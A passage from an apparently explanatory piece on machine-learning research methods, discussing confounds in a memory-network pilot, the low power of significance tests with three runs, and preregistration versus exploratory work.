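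But those runs would not show why A leads or whether it would lead on other tasks. In Reveron-Fonseca's pilot, a network with memory beat one without it by 17 to 42 points on all three seeds. The gap was real, but most of it came from knowing the time, so it did not establish that the task required memory. In the larger study, a memory-free network of the same size came within 3.3 points of the one with memory when it was given the current time step. Similarly, a probe that appears to detect lies may be detecting the wording of a template, and running more seeds would not reveal this.

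### Would strict tests hide early ideas?

Researchers would discard good ideas if they dropped every one that failed a significance test. With three runs of each method, a true lead of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs, the usual test would detect the lead less than 10 percent of the time. A nonsignificant result from such a study is therefore almost no evidence against the idea.

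Vaccaro replies that preregistration allows exploration if researchers label it, and that a surprising result becomes more credible if a registered study later confirms it. Researchers can also use different standards for different decisions. An idea deserves more runs as long as the interval for its gap still includes a useful improvement. Suppose the smallest useful gap is 0.02. The interval for the second task in the rewritten claim is −0.035 to 0.055, which is no reason to abandon A or to recommend it over B. Recommending A should take stronger evidence than continuing to test it, because other people will rely on the recommendation.
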